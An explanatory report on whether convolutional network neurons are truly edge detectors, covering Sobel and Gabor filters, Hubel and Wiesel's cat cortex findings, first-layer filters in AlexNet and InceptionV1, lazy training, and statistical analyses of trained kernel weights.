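# Edge detectors and specialised neurons in convolutional networks

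## What a convolutional neuron computes and what counts as an edge detector

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly for images, that passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer applies small grids of numbers, called weights, at every position of its input and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final output, such as the label "cat", is usually right. Although nobody sets the weights by hand, some of them regularly end up looking like the edge filters that engineers had designed decades earlier, and people who teach or write about these networks commonly say that the networks contain "edge detectors".

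An edge is a place where brightness or colour changes sharply, such as the outline of a dark cup on a pale table. Edges often coincide with the boundaries of objects, so they are useful for almost any visual task. For this reason, the MIT textbook chapter *Image Derivatives* calls it unsurprising that networks trained on visual tasks learn filters that respond to edges. Whether these filters should be called "detectors" depends on what the word implies and what a single neuron computes.

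### One neuron at one position

A colour photograph enters the network as three channels, which are grids of numbers giving the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A kernel is a small grid of weights, say 3×3, that links one input channel to one output channel. In this report, a filter is the set of all kernels that feed one output channel, though some papers use the word for a single kernel. A first-layer filter for colour images therefore has three kernels. Applying the filter at every position produces the output channel, a new map of values, and the next layer takes these maps as input. Since the weights are the same at every position, the whole output channel counts as one neuron, or unit.

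The activation of neuron k at row i and column j is

a(k, i, j) = ReLU( b(k) + Σ w(k, c, u, v) · x(c, i+u, j+v) )

where x(c, i+u, j+v) is the value of input channel c at a small offset (u, v) from the current position, w is the weight for that channel and offset, and the sum runs over all channels and all offsets in the kernel. The bias b(k) is one fixed number per neuron, which works as a threshold when it is negative. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

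A neuron's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect its output at one position. In the first layer, this is the area under the kernel. The receptive field grows with depth, so if the first two layers both use 3×3 kernels that move one pixel at a time, a neuron in the second layer has a receptive field of 5×5 pixels.

In mathematics, convolution rotates the kernel by 180 degrees before sliding it. The formula above skips the rotation, so its proper name is correlation. Most image-processing libraries also compute correlation, though people call it convolution, according to Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a set of lecture notes largely drafted by an AI model. Deep learning libraries do the same. The two operations give identical results for symmetric kernels but differ in sign for edge kernels, which is why some books print the kernels below with plus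 and minus exchanged.

### A step from dark to bright

When the kernel [-1, 0, 1], with a bias of zero, is applied to a row of six pixels, it subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. Only the four inner pixels have neighbours on both sides, so the row gives four results.

| Input row | Weighted sums | Activations after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 2 2 8 8 8 (dark to bright) | 0, 6, 6, 0 | 0, 6, 6, 0 |
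| 8 8 8 2 2 2 (bright to dark) | 0, −6, −6, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 52 52 52 58 58 58 (first row plus 50) | 0, 6, 6, 0 | 0, 6, 6, 0 |
| 2 3 4 5 6 7 (steady ramp) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 2 8 2 8 2 8 (finest stripes) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 2 8 2 2 2 (one bright pixel) | 6, 0, −6, 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0 |

The neuron responds to the dark-to-bright step where the brightness changes and outputs zero elsewhere. Reversing the step makes the sums negative, and ReLU sets them to zero, so the neuron responds to only one polarity of edge. To detect both, a network must have a second neuron with the weights negated, and trained networks do have such pairs. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020) catalogued the early neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, and found that its oriented first-layer filters are almost always paired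 with a negated version. Neurons in the next layer add the two activations together, which in the example above would give 6 at the step whichever side is dark.

Adding 50 to every pixel does not change the response of a neuron with weights -1, 0 and 1. Adding a constant c to every input raises the weighted sum by c times the sum of the weights, which is zero here. With the kernel [-1, 0, 2], whose weights sum to 1, adding 50 would raise the result by 50 at every position, whether or not there is an edge. Doubling every pixel value, however, doubles the original neuron's response, so its output combines how edge-like the patch is with how much contrast it has.

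The last three rows show cases where the response is a poor guide to edges. A steady ramp, such as soft shading across a wall, contains no edge but gives a response everywhere. Stripes one pixel wide change sharply at every pixel but give no response, because the left and right neighbours are always equal. A single bright pixel gives as strong a response as the step does. The kernel computes a difference between two places, and calling this edge detection is a rather generous interpretation for a kernel this small.

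### The Sobel kernel and the Gabor function

Engineers met the same trouble and improved the kernel. Sobel and Feldman (2015), in *An Isotropic 3x3 Image Gradient Operator*, documented an operator that they had developed in 1968 and that is still in common use:

```
-1  0  1
-2  0  2
-1  0  1
```

The Sobel filter for vertical edges takes the difference between pixels from left to right, with weights [-1, 0, 1], and a weighted sum from top to bottom, with weights [1, 2, 1]. The weights in the resulting 3×3 grid sum to zero. The filter outputs 4h at a vertical edge where brightness rises by h, but at most 2h near a single pixel that is brighter than its surroundings by h, so it responds more strongly to an extended edge than to a dot. Rotating the grid by 90 degrees gives the version for horizontal edges.

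The averaging also suppresses noise. Birchfield scaled several kernels to respond equally to an ideal step and then applied them to a flat, noisy region. The standard deviation of the output was 20.93 for the plain difference and 12.97 for Sobel. The ratio of 0.62 is close to the theoretical value of 0.61 for noise that is independent from pixel to pixel.

The Sobel kernel is only broadly tuned to orientation. For a smooth change of brightness, its response falls off roughly with the cosine of the angle between the direction of the change and the kernel's direction, so at 45 degrees it still has about 70% of its full strength. A filter must be larger than 3×3 to be more selective.

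The usual model for larger oriented filters is the Gabor function, a wave that fades out in all directions:

g(x, y) = exp( −(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ² ) · cos( 2πx′/λ + ψ )

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The angle θ rotates the pattern and so sets the orientation; strictly, it is the direction across the stripes. The wavelength λ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next. The width σ of the Gaussian envelope (the bell-shaped fade-out) sets how far the pattern extends, and together with λ it decides how many stripes are visible. The aspect ratio γ makes the envelope long or short in the direction of the stripes: below 1, the filter is elongated along them.

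The phase ψ determines whether the filter suits lines or edges. At ψ = 0, the filter has a positive central stripe with negative flanks, which matches a bright line. At ψ = −90°, the cosine becomes a sine, negative on one side and positive on the other. This matches a dark-to-bright edge and resembles a larger, smoother version of Sobel's grid. The edge filter's weights sum to exactly zero, but the line filter's weights sum to a fraction exp(−2π²σ²/λ²) of the envelope's total. That fraction is under 1% when σ is half a wavelength but 29% when σ is a quarter of one, so a filter that looks like a good Gabor can still respond to uniform brightness.

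*Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex* (2016), a review of models of biological vision, uses the Gabor function as the standard linear description of orientation-selective cells but notes that other formulas are possible. The MIT chapter describes one such family, the derivatives of a Gaussian, which have also been used to model visual neurons. Gabor functions and Gaussian derivatives can be hard to tell apart on a 7×7 grid of weights, and calling a filter "Gabor-like" describes its shape without establishing where that shape came from.

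### Where the idea of an oriented detector came from

Both the vocabulary and the expectation of finding edge detectors come from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They began with round spots of light and dark, which work well on cells in the retina, but the cortical cells did not respond. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, reports that in 1958, after several hours on one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the instrument and the cell fired "like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the thin line of shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, not to the dot.

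Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, reported on 45 cells, each studied for two to nine hours. One cell responded strongly to a vertical slit of light but not to the same slit laid horizontally, or to a disc of light that covered its whole receptive field. They explained this with a map of the receptive field, in which light in a central vertical strip excited the cell and light on either side inhibited it. A vertical slit covered only the excitatory strip, while a horizontal one covered a little of the strip and much of the inhibitory regions beside it.

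In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) classified 233 of 303 cells as "simple", meaning that a map of a cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions was enough to predict, at least roughly, its response to other shapes. They mapped the regions of 116 of these cells in detail. Only 17 had one excitatory and one inhibitory region side by side. The best stationary stimulus for these was a border between light and dark exactly over the boundary between the regions, which they called an "edge". The other 99 had a central strip with a flank on each side and responded better to bars and slits than to edges, so by this count most of the visual cortex's so-called edge detectors were line detectors. The cells were also much more sharply tuned to orientation than a Sobel kernel. For those with narrow central strips, turning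 the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it.

Simple cells resemble the formula for a convolutional neuron. Their excitatory regions correspond to positive weights and their inhibitory regions to negative ones, the effects of diffuse light cancel because the two nearly balance, and a firing rate, like a ReLU output, cannot fall below zero. But when the bright side of an edge fell on the inhibitory region, the cell fired as the light was turned off, whereas a ReLU neuron shown a reversed edge outputs zero. Hubel and Wiesel also found 70 "complex" cells that no map of excitatory and inhibitory regions could describe, many of which responded regardless of the exact position of the stimulus. Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024) later fitted models to recorded cells and found a continuum from simple to complex rather than a sharp division,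 with Gabor functions fitting most of the spatial receptive fields well.

The computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima based the layout of his 1979 neocognitron on the visual cortex. It alternated layers of "S-cells", which extract local features, with layers of "C-cells", which tolerate small shifts in those features, and it became a model for later convolutional networks. A similar layout does not guarantee that a trained network will learn the same detectors as the cortex.

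### Three claims inside the word "detector"

Calling a neuron an edge detector can mean that its weights have the shape of an edge filter, that it responds selectively to edges, or that the network uses its response as information about edges. These claims need different evidence, but people switch between them without noticing.

A claim about a filter's shape can be checked from the weights alone, but it requires the weights on every input channel. Suppose a filter has the kernel [-1, 0, 1] on the red channel, [1, 0, -1] on the green and zeros on the blue. The red and green kernels are each textbook edge kernels, but they cancel on a grey image, where red and green are equal. The neuron therefore does not respond to black-and-white edges, only to changes between red and green. This is why a statistic about individual kernels doesn't establish what any neuron detects. It also matters how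 closely a kernel fits an edge pattern and what other patterns would fit equally well, since a 3×3 kernel has only nine numbers and even a random one will often have larger weights on one side than the other.

Showing that a neuron responds selectively to edges requires recording its activations on a range of inputs, with the bias and ReLU in place. The bias can stop a neuron from responding even if its kernel has the perfect shape for detecting edges. For example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, a neuron with the kernel [-1, 0, 1] and a bias of −300 never responds. The inputs should include edges at many orientations, positions and contrasts. They must also include things that are not edges, such as dots, ramps, textures and ordinary photographs, to distinguish an edge detector from a neuron that responds to everything. Hubel and Wiesel had this kind of evidence. They could not see the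 connection strengths, so they inferred a map of each cell's receptive field from its responses.

A neuron can respond selectively to edges without having edge-shaped weights. According to Olah and colleagues, the InceptionV1 neurons that add the responses of a filter and its negative are in a layer of 1×1 kernels, each of which is a single number with no shape. These neurons still respond to edges, and more reliably than the filters they combine, because their response depends less on which side is dark or exactly where the edge lies.

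Use is the hardest to establish because it depends on what happens after the neuron. Researchers have to examine which neurons in later layers take this one as input, with what weights, and how the output changes when they remove or overwrite its activation (an ablation). If the output doesn't change, the neuron may still be in use, since a neighbouring neuron may carry much the same information and compensate for the loss. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) argued in *Network model of shape-from-shading* that a neuron's function arises from both its receptive field and its "projective field", the neurons to which it sends its output. Olah and colleagues give an example in which neurons' use differs from what their responses suggest. Some InceptionV1 neurons look like triangle detectors, but later layers often seem to treat them just as detectors of several edges at once, or combine them with many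 other neurons to find convex boundaries.

### Why the first layer is the easy case

In the first layer, the shape of the weights nearly determines the response. The weights multiply pixels directly, so a filter with three kernels can be drawn as a small colour picture, as in the well-known images of first-layer filters from AlexNet, a 2012 network. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the neuron is most active when the input looks like the weights. This holds for patches of equal overall strength (equal sum of squared pixel values), among which the patch proportional to the weights gives the largest weighted sum. Otherwise, a poor match with high contrast can produce a larger sum than a good match with low contrast.

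The rule still holds in deeper layers, but the input is no longer an image. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two convolutional layers as a four-dimensional array, with dimensions for horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Fixing both channels leaves one kernel, which is easy to draw but hard to interpret. If the input channel responds to fur, the kernel [-1, 0, 1] compares the amount of fur on the left with the amount on the right. It looks like an edge kernel, but it detects a border of fur, or perhaps something nobody has a name for.

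Later layers also have far more weights to look at. In the small network that Farhadi and Pratt (2026) show in a University of Washington lecture, the first layer has 16 filters of three 7×7 kernels each, which can be shown as 16 small colour images. The second layer has 20 filters of 16 kernels each, or 320 grids, and the third has 400. Farhadi and Pratt note on their slide that these higher filters can be visualised but are "not that interesting". One option is to look only at the largest weights, as Voss and colleagues generally do, though they admit that they do not know how much of the explanation lies in the many small ones.

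Multiplying the weights of successive layers together, ignoring the ReLU between them, translates deep weights back towards the pixels but can hide real connections. In the step example, a second-layer neuron that adds the outputs of [-1, 0, 1] and its negative, [1, 0, -1], responds to steps of both polarities. Without the ReLU, the two kernels sum to [0, 0, 0], as if the neuron had no connection to the image. Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in InceptionV1, in a neuron that responds to object boundaries. It takes input from neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, in both arrangements. Fine-texture neurons two layers back excite it in one arrangement and inhibit it in the other, and the two effects nearly cancel in the multiplied weights.

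## What the first layer's weights look like after training

The best-known pictures of first-layer filters come from AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into 1000 categories. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11×11 pixels in three colours. The weights started as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a picture of them before training would have shown only coloured noise. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) shows the filters after five to six days of training on 1.2 million photographs. They include striped patterns in many orientations and spacings, along with blobs of colour.

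The network was too big for one graphics card, so each of two cards held half the filters, and the second layer's filters took input only from first-layer filters on the same card. After training, the 48 first-layer filters on one card were largely colourless and the 48 on the other were largely coloured. This happened in every run, whatever the random starting weights, though which card held the coloured filters could vary.

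### The same filters in other networks

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) wrote that anything other than Gabor-like filters and colour blobs in the first layer made people suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. They observed that these familiar filters appeared in networks trained on different datasets and for different purposes, including some trained without labels, but they did not count how often. Their remark also suggests a bias in the literature, since researchers who treat odd-looking filters as a fault will tend to retrain the network before publishing.

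Yosinski et al. (2014) tested whether the filters are useful beyond the task that produced them. They split ImageNet's 1000 classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first layer of one network, froze it, and trained the other seven layers on the other half's classes. Accuracy was almost the same as for a network trained entirely on those classes, about 62.5%, and copying the first two layers worked almost as well. Frozen random filters did clearly worse. The learned filters are therefore general, at least across different sets of ImageNet photographs. But the experiment tested the layer as a whole, and any set of broadly useful filters would have given a similar result, whether or not they detected edges.

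Later work supports the description of the filters as Gabor-like. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) reports on networks whose first-layer filters had to be Gabor functions. Their accuracy was close to that of standard networks on several datasets, and sometimes better. In a version of AlexNet, the filters became edges, bars and blobs like those of the original. The constraint guarantees some of this resemblance, so the accuracy is the more informative result.

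Blobs are compatible with that constraint because an edge filter and a blob can be two settings of the same Gabor function. If the function's wavelength is much longer than the width of its envelope, the wave hardly changes inside the envelope and only the bell shape remains.

Researchers sorted the 64 neurons in InceptionV1's first layer by hand, classing 44% as Gabor filters, 42% as colour contrast and 14% as neither. A colour-contrast filter has one colour on one side and roughly the opposite colour on the other. The researchers found that Gabor and colour-contrast filters made up most of the first layer in every vision model they had looked at. They called their categories ad hoc, and they had given many neurons in their wider catalogue of the network's early layers only a few minutes' attention.

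The share of edge detectors in this layer depends on what counts as an edge. A colour-contrast filter responds to a border between, say, blue and yellow, even if both are equally bright. Up to 86% of the neurons have the shape of an edge detector if such borders count, but closer to 44% do if only changes in brightness count.

### Edges that depend on colour

Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, set a stricter standard for edge detectors. They argued from a textbook definition of an edge that a detector should ignore the patch's overall brightness, which colour channel the change occurs in, and which side is brighter.

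No single first-layer neuron can respond to both an edge and its photographic negative without also responding to a flat grey patch. Averaging the two edge patches gives flat grey. A neuron's weighted sum is linear, so its sum for the grey patch is the average of its sums for the two edge patches. If both of those sums exceed the neuron's threshold, the sum for the grey patch does too.

Le and Kayal trained a single neuron to tell 5×5 patches containing a 45-degree edge in random colours from patches of random noise. After 1000 updates, the neuron was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. A small network with three hidden neurons reached 99.9% accuracy.

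They then ran a similar test, with edges at many angles, on VGG-16, an already trained image classifier. The paper gives the network's training data as ImageNet in one place and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in another. For each neuron they chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the test patches themselves, so the results are upper limits. The best neuron in the first layer reached about 56%, the best in the second reached 60% to 63%, depending on the angle, and the best neurons in the third reached 87% to 98%.

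The test rules out a first-layer neuron that detects edges regardless of colour and polarity, but first-layer neurons may still respond to edges. A Sobel kernel followed by ReLU would also fail the test, because it responds to only one polarity.

To find out how much this matters for recognising objects, Le and Kayal built a first-layer neuron that comes closer to their definition:

activation = b + Σ α(c) · | w · (p(c) − mean of p(c)) |

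Here p(c) is the patch in colour channel c, w is a grid of weights shared by all channels, and α(c) is a positive weight for each channel. Subtracting the mean removes overall brightness, and the absolute value removes polarity. They compared networks with and without these neurons on ordinary images, negatives and images with shifted colours. The networks were a modified VGG, tested on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet, tested on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced 200-class version of ImageNet. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, averaged over ten training runs.

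| Network | Ordinary images | Negatives | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, standard first layer | 82.8 | 32.7 | 61.4 |
| VGG, edge neurons | 77.5 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| VGG, standard, trained with colour shifts | 82.3 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| ResNet, standard first layer | 52.4 | 11.6 | 31.0 |
| ResNet, edge neurons | 44.1 | 42.5 | 33.6 |

The standard networks rely on colour. On negatives, the VGG lost 60.5% of its accuracy and the ResNet 77.9%. The edge-neuron networks did far better on negatives, mostly because of how they are built. Inverting an image reverses the sign of every difference, and the absolute value discards the sign. On CIFAR-10, the outputs of the edge neurons changed by only about one part in ten million. Shifted colours are a fairer test, and on these the edge neurons reduced the loss of accuracy from 25.8% to 5.6% for the VGG and from 41.0% to 23.9% for the ResNet. They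 also made both networks less accurate on ordinary images, where colour is a useful clue.

The standard VGG in the third row, which was trained with colour-shifted images but had an unmodified first layer, lost only 2.3% of its accuracy on shifted colours. Le and Kayal attribute much of this improvement to later layers learning to handle the variation. A network with many colour-dependent filters in its first layer therefore doesn't necessarily rely on colour as a whole.

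The drawings of the filters fit these results. The standard VGG's 64 filters included several versions of the same edge in different colours, such as deep orange above light blue and light orange above deep blue. The edge-neuron network had only one copy of each shape and more kinds of shapes, including thin lines, multiple lines and corners.

### A digit classifier without visible detectors

Some networks learn their task without forming any recognisable filters. One researcher trained an example handwritten-digit classifier from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The classifier's first layer has 32 kernels of 5×5 weights, which the researcher expected to become sensitive to lines, edges and perhaps curves. After 20,000 training steps, the network classified 99.2% of digits correctly, but the kernels looked as random as they did at the start.

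Training moved the weights by only about 0.0005, one two-hundredth of their initial standard deviation of 0.1. If weights between −0.2 and 0.2 are drawn in 256 shades of grey, each shade covers about 0.0016, so a change this small would be invisible. The runs started from different random kernels and all reached the same accuracy, even when the researcher froze the first layer.

This is an informal report on one small network and an easy task. Good accuracy is not evidence that the first layer contains edge detectors. Digits are mostly pale strokes on a plain background, so almost any set of local filters will preserve where the strokes are. Each random kernel also responds most strongly to its own pattern, and the later layers can use these 32 kernels' responses even if none of the patterns is one a person would name.

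### How a network can learn while its weights barely move

A network has a great many weights, and small changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the output. If the changes are small enough, the output depends on them almost linearly:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + Σ [∂f(w₀, x)/∂w(p)] · [w(p) − w₀(p)]

where w₀ stands for the starting weights and the sum runs over every weight p. The derivatives are fixed by the random start. They act as a large set of ready-made features, and training only decides how much of each to use. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this "lazy training". They argue that it comes from the scale of the model's output and not from the number of weights as such.

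A model with a single weight w shows the effect of scale. Suppose its output is α(w² − 1), the correct output is 1, and training starts at w = 1, where the output is zero. If α is 1, the weight must rise to about 1.41, and the slope of the output with respect to w rises by 41%. If α is 100, the weight only has to rise to about 1.005, and the slope rises by half a percent. Both models learn the correct output, but in the second the slope changes so little that a straight line closely approximates the output throughout training.

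For squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a condition that guarantees lazy training. With one weight it reads

κ = |f(w₀) − y| · |f″(w₀)| / f′(w₀)² ≪ 1

where y is the correct output. In the example κ equals 1/(2α), which is 0.5 when α is 1 and 0.005 when α is 100.

They also studied lazy training in convolutional networks by multiplying the output of VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, by factors of up to ten million and training it on CIFAR-10. They measured how lazy each network was by the share of its ReLU neurons that were active for the same inputs before and after training. As the factor grew, accuracy fell sharply and then levelled off. In a second experiment with wider networks, the lazy versions kept 100% of their activation patterns, on average. The lazy VGG-11 classified 61.7% of test images correctly, compared with 89.7% for the standard version. For a ResNet, the figures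 were 56.7% and 91.0%.

Fixed features explain only part of this gap. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy even on their training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to poor conditioning, meaning that some combinations of weights learn extremely slowly. Two older methods with fixed, unlearned features reached 82.3% and 84.2%, and a linearised convolutional network designed by other researchers to avoid the conditioning problem reached 77.4%. All three were still less accurate than the standard networks.

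Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that fully connected networks generally did better with lazy training, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when their features changed.

It is unclear whether the digit classifier was lazy in this sense. Its convolutional weights barely changed, but the researcher did not report on its fully connected layers, which may have changed a lot. If those layers learned in the ordinary way on top of nearly random filters, the drawings would look the same.

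*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) studies how learning divides between layers. Consider a hidden neuron with incoming weights w and one outgoing weight a. The error signal reaching w is proportional to a, while the signal reaching a grows with w. If w starts large and a small, training mainly changes a, and w keeps its direction, so the filter keeps its random shape. If w starts small and a large, w can turn quickly towards a useful pattern.

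In experiments on convolutional image classifiers, changing the starting size of the first layer's weights changed how fast that layer learned relative to the rest of the network. Faster learning brought its filters closer to edge detectors, and slower learning had the opposite effect. Whether edge filters appear therefore depends partly on the scale of the starting weights, as well as on the images and the task. The standard deviation of AlexNet's starting weights was a tenth of the digit classifier's, which fits this account, but the two networks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

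### What inspection by eye can establish

A drawing of a large filter's weights is good evidence that training has organised them. Each first-layer AlexNet filter has 363 weights, and that many random numbers would almost never form smooth stripes. The drawing also shows roughly which orientation, spacing and colours the filter responds to most strongly, but not how selective the neuron is or how later layers use it.

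The same judgement is much less reliable with 3×3 kernels. If nine weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the chance that they correlate above 0.7 with a Sobel kernel at some angle is about 13%, so a layer of 64 random kernels would contain about eight plausible edge detectors before any training. For an 11×11 kernel and an edge pattern that also varies only in angle, the chance is below one in 10¹⁶. VGG-16 has 3×3 kernels in its first layer, but Le and Kayal gave their own VGG a larger first-layer kernel to make the filters easier to see. Networks whose filters are easy to inspect are therefore likely to be over-represented among published drawings.

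A filter that looks noisy can still be a good detector. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so fine-grained noise in the weights largely cancels out in the weighted sum. InceptionV1's first-layer filters look messy, and the team that catalogued them suspected that the training signal had not reached the early layers very well. A later version of the network with batch normalisation, a technique that makes deep networks easier to train, has crisper filters. Drawing each filter with its own colour scale can also mislead, because a filter with weights near zero then looks as strong as any other.

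Selective display is easier to guard against. The AlexNet paper shows all 96 filters, so readers can look for the ones that do not fit the description. *Understanding How ConvNets See*, a set of lecture slides (Guerzhoy, 2016), shows nine first-layer features from an ImageNet classifier. Nine examples can show that Gabor-like filters exist but not how common they are. One could pick nine Gabor filters from InceptionV1's first layer, nine colour contrasts, or the nine neurons that fit neither category.

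## What the statistics of convolution weights can and cannot show

Researchers can avoid choosing which filters to display by measuring every weight in a network. These measurements range from histograms of single weights to the main patterns in more than a billion kernels. They show clearly that trained weights differ from random ones, but they reveal much less about edge detectors, because an edge kernel's behaviour depends on how its weights are arranged, and most of these statistics either ignore position or average over many kernels.

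### The same nine weights in a different order

The two kernels below contain the same nine numbers: three zeros, two 1s, two −1s, one 2 and one −2.

```
Sobel           Rearranged
-1  0  1         1 -2  1
-2  0  2         0  0  0
-1  0  1        -1  2 -1
```

Take a patch with a vertical edge, in which each of the three rows reads 2, 8, 8. Adding up the products row by row gives

Sobel: (−2 + 0 + 8) + (−4 + 0 + 16) + (−2 + 0 + 8) = 24

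Rearranged: (2 − 16 + 8) + 0 + (−2 + 16 − 8) = −6 + 6 = 0

Each column and each row of the rearranged kernel sums to zero, so it gives zero for every vertical or horizontal edge. A tilted edge where brightness rises by h can produce a sum of up to 2h, but so can a single pixel that is brighter than its surroundings by h.

The two kernels have the same histogram of weights, the same mean and spread, and the same value for any other statistic that ignores the positions of the nine weights. There are 15,120 different ways to arrange these weights in a 3×3 grid, and only eight of them are Sobel kernels, counting the diagonal versions.

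In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on handwritten digits and found that the weights had heavy tails, meaning there were more very large weights than a normal distribution would produce. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the weights had heavy tails in the early layers and were close to normally distributed in the deeper ones. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that the heavy tails may come from localised filters, which have a few large weights in one small region and many near zero elsewhere.

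That is a reasonable guess, but shuffling the weights within every kernel would leave the tails unchanged. The pooled weights would also have heavy tails if every kernel in a layer were normally distributed noise but some kernels were much stronger than others. The Student-t distribution, which the same researchers fitted to the ResNet's weights, can arise this way, as a mixture of normal distributions of different widths.

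Comparing weights at different positions was more informative. In 3×3 kernels, neighbouring weights were strongly correlated, so a large positive weight tended to be next to other positive weights. In the first layer of the digit network, distant weights were negatively correlated, as they would be if kernels had a positive side and a negative side. In the ResNet, the correlations appeared in every layer and grew stronger with depth.

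### The principal components of a billion kernels

A 3×3 kernel can be treated as a point with nine coordinates, one for each position in the grid. The principal components of a set of kernels are the directions in which these points vary most. Each direction also consists of nine numbers, so it can be drawn as a 3×3 pattern. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) applied this method to 1,464,797,156 kernels from 21,436 layers of 647 models. The models cover 11 tasks and 71 training datasets, but 355 of the 647 models are ImageNet classifiers.

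The method starts with a matrix X that has one row of nine numbers per kernel. After subtracting the mean kernel X̄ from every row, Gavrikov and Keuper factorised the result:

X − X̄ = U D Vᵀ

The rows of Vᵀ are the nine components. The numbers d(i) on the diagonal of D measure how much the kernels vary along each one, so the share of the variance that belongs to component i is

â(i) = d(i)² / Σ d(j)²

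Each kernel equals the mean kernel plus a weighted sum of the nine components. Every kernel was first divided by its largest absolute weight, so that kernels could be compared by shape regardless of strength. The mean of all the scaled kernels is almost flat, with all nine weights between −0.036 and −0.045. A collection with equal numbers of edge kernels and their negatives would also have a flat mean, so the flat mean is not evidence for or against edge kernels.

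They then computed two numbers for each layer:

sparsity = (kernels whose nine weights are all near zero) / (all kernels in the layer)

H = −Σ â(i) · log₁₀ â(i)

H is the entropy of the variance shares. It is zero if a single component accounts for all the variation, in which case the kernels differ only in how much of one pattern they contain. It reaches its maximum of log₁₀ 9, about 0.95, if all nine components are equally important, as they would be for a large set of independent random weights. To set a threshold for randomness, Gavrikov and Keuper drew random kernels in sets of many sizes, recorded the lowest entropy at each set size, and fitted a curve to these values. They call a layer random if its entropy is above the curve.

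The average entropy was 0.69, equivalent to about five equally strong components. It fell with depth from an average of 0.75 (between five and six components) to 0.5 (about three). Sparsity averaged 0.12 but varied widely between layers. 56.5% of layers had almost no near-zero kernels, while in 9.9% more than half the kernels were near zero.

Both trends were extreme in networks far larger than their task required. Gavrikov and Keuper trained standard architectures on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where even the smallest versions performed nearly perfectly. The proportion of near-zero kernels rose with depth, and the entropy of some deep layers dropped almost to zero, so these layers held little more than one pattern at different strengths. The effect was stronger for CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes as CIFAR-100. By contrast, "robust" ImageNet models, trained to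 withstand small deliberate changes to an image, had higher entropy at every depth and almost no near-zero kernels in their deeper layers.

The entropy and sparsity of a layer's kernels are useful for judging how much of its capacity training has used, but they don't show whether the kernels detect edges. Rearranging the nine weights in the same way in every kernel would change how the components look, but not their variance shares, and therefore not the entropy. The sparsity would also stay the same. For example, a layer containing only Sobel kernels of different strengths has an entropy of zero, and it would still have an entropy of zero after the weights were rearranged.

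High entropy is also hard to interpret. The discriminators of GANs, networks trained to tell generated images from real ones, had kernels that were close to random by this measure, even though training had succeeded. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that by the end of training the fakes are so good that the discriminator can no longer tell them from real images.

The drawings of the components do preserve position. They looked alike for most tasks and image types, although the order of the components sometimes changed. Retraining the same small ResNet from different random weights also gave almost the same distribution of kernels along each component. These similarities don't establish that all these networks learn the same detectors, because the comparison treats each component separately. It leaves out which components occur together in a kernel and which kernels belong to the same neuron.

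### How much of a kernel is a gradient

Another way to describe kernels is to fix the nine patterns in advance. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses on blocks of pixels, builds them from the three sequences [1, 1, 1], [-1, 0, 1] and [1, -2, 1]. Choosing one sequence for the horizontal direction and one for the vertical gives nine 3×3 patterns. The constant pattern has equal weights, and the two gradient patterns change steadily across the kernel, one horizontally and the other vertically.

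Any kernel is a weighted sum of these patterns. A kernel's energy is the sum of its squared weights, and when the patterns are scaled to the same length, the square of each coefficient gives that pattern's share of the energy. These shares distinguish the two kernels from the start of the section. The Sobel kernel has 89% of its energy in the horizontal gradient. The rearranged kernel has none in the constant or the gradients, because it is itself one of the other six patterns.

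In *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025) measured these shares in two ImageNet classifiers to support an analogy between convolution and relativistic physics. The constant and the two gradients together held 79% of the kernel energy in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet50. If the weights were independent and random, each of the nine patterns would hold an equal share on average, so these three would hold 33%. Before training, the energy was spread evenly.

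However, the 79% includes the constant pattern, and a constant kernel blurs its input. For example, a kernel whose three rows are all [0, 1, 2] is the constant pattern plus a gradient, so all its energy lies in the three favoured patterns. It gives 72 on a uniform patch of brightness 8, and no vertical edge between brightness 2 and 8 can give more. Kernels can therefore have a high combined share and still mostly measure brightness.

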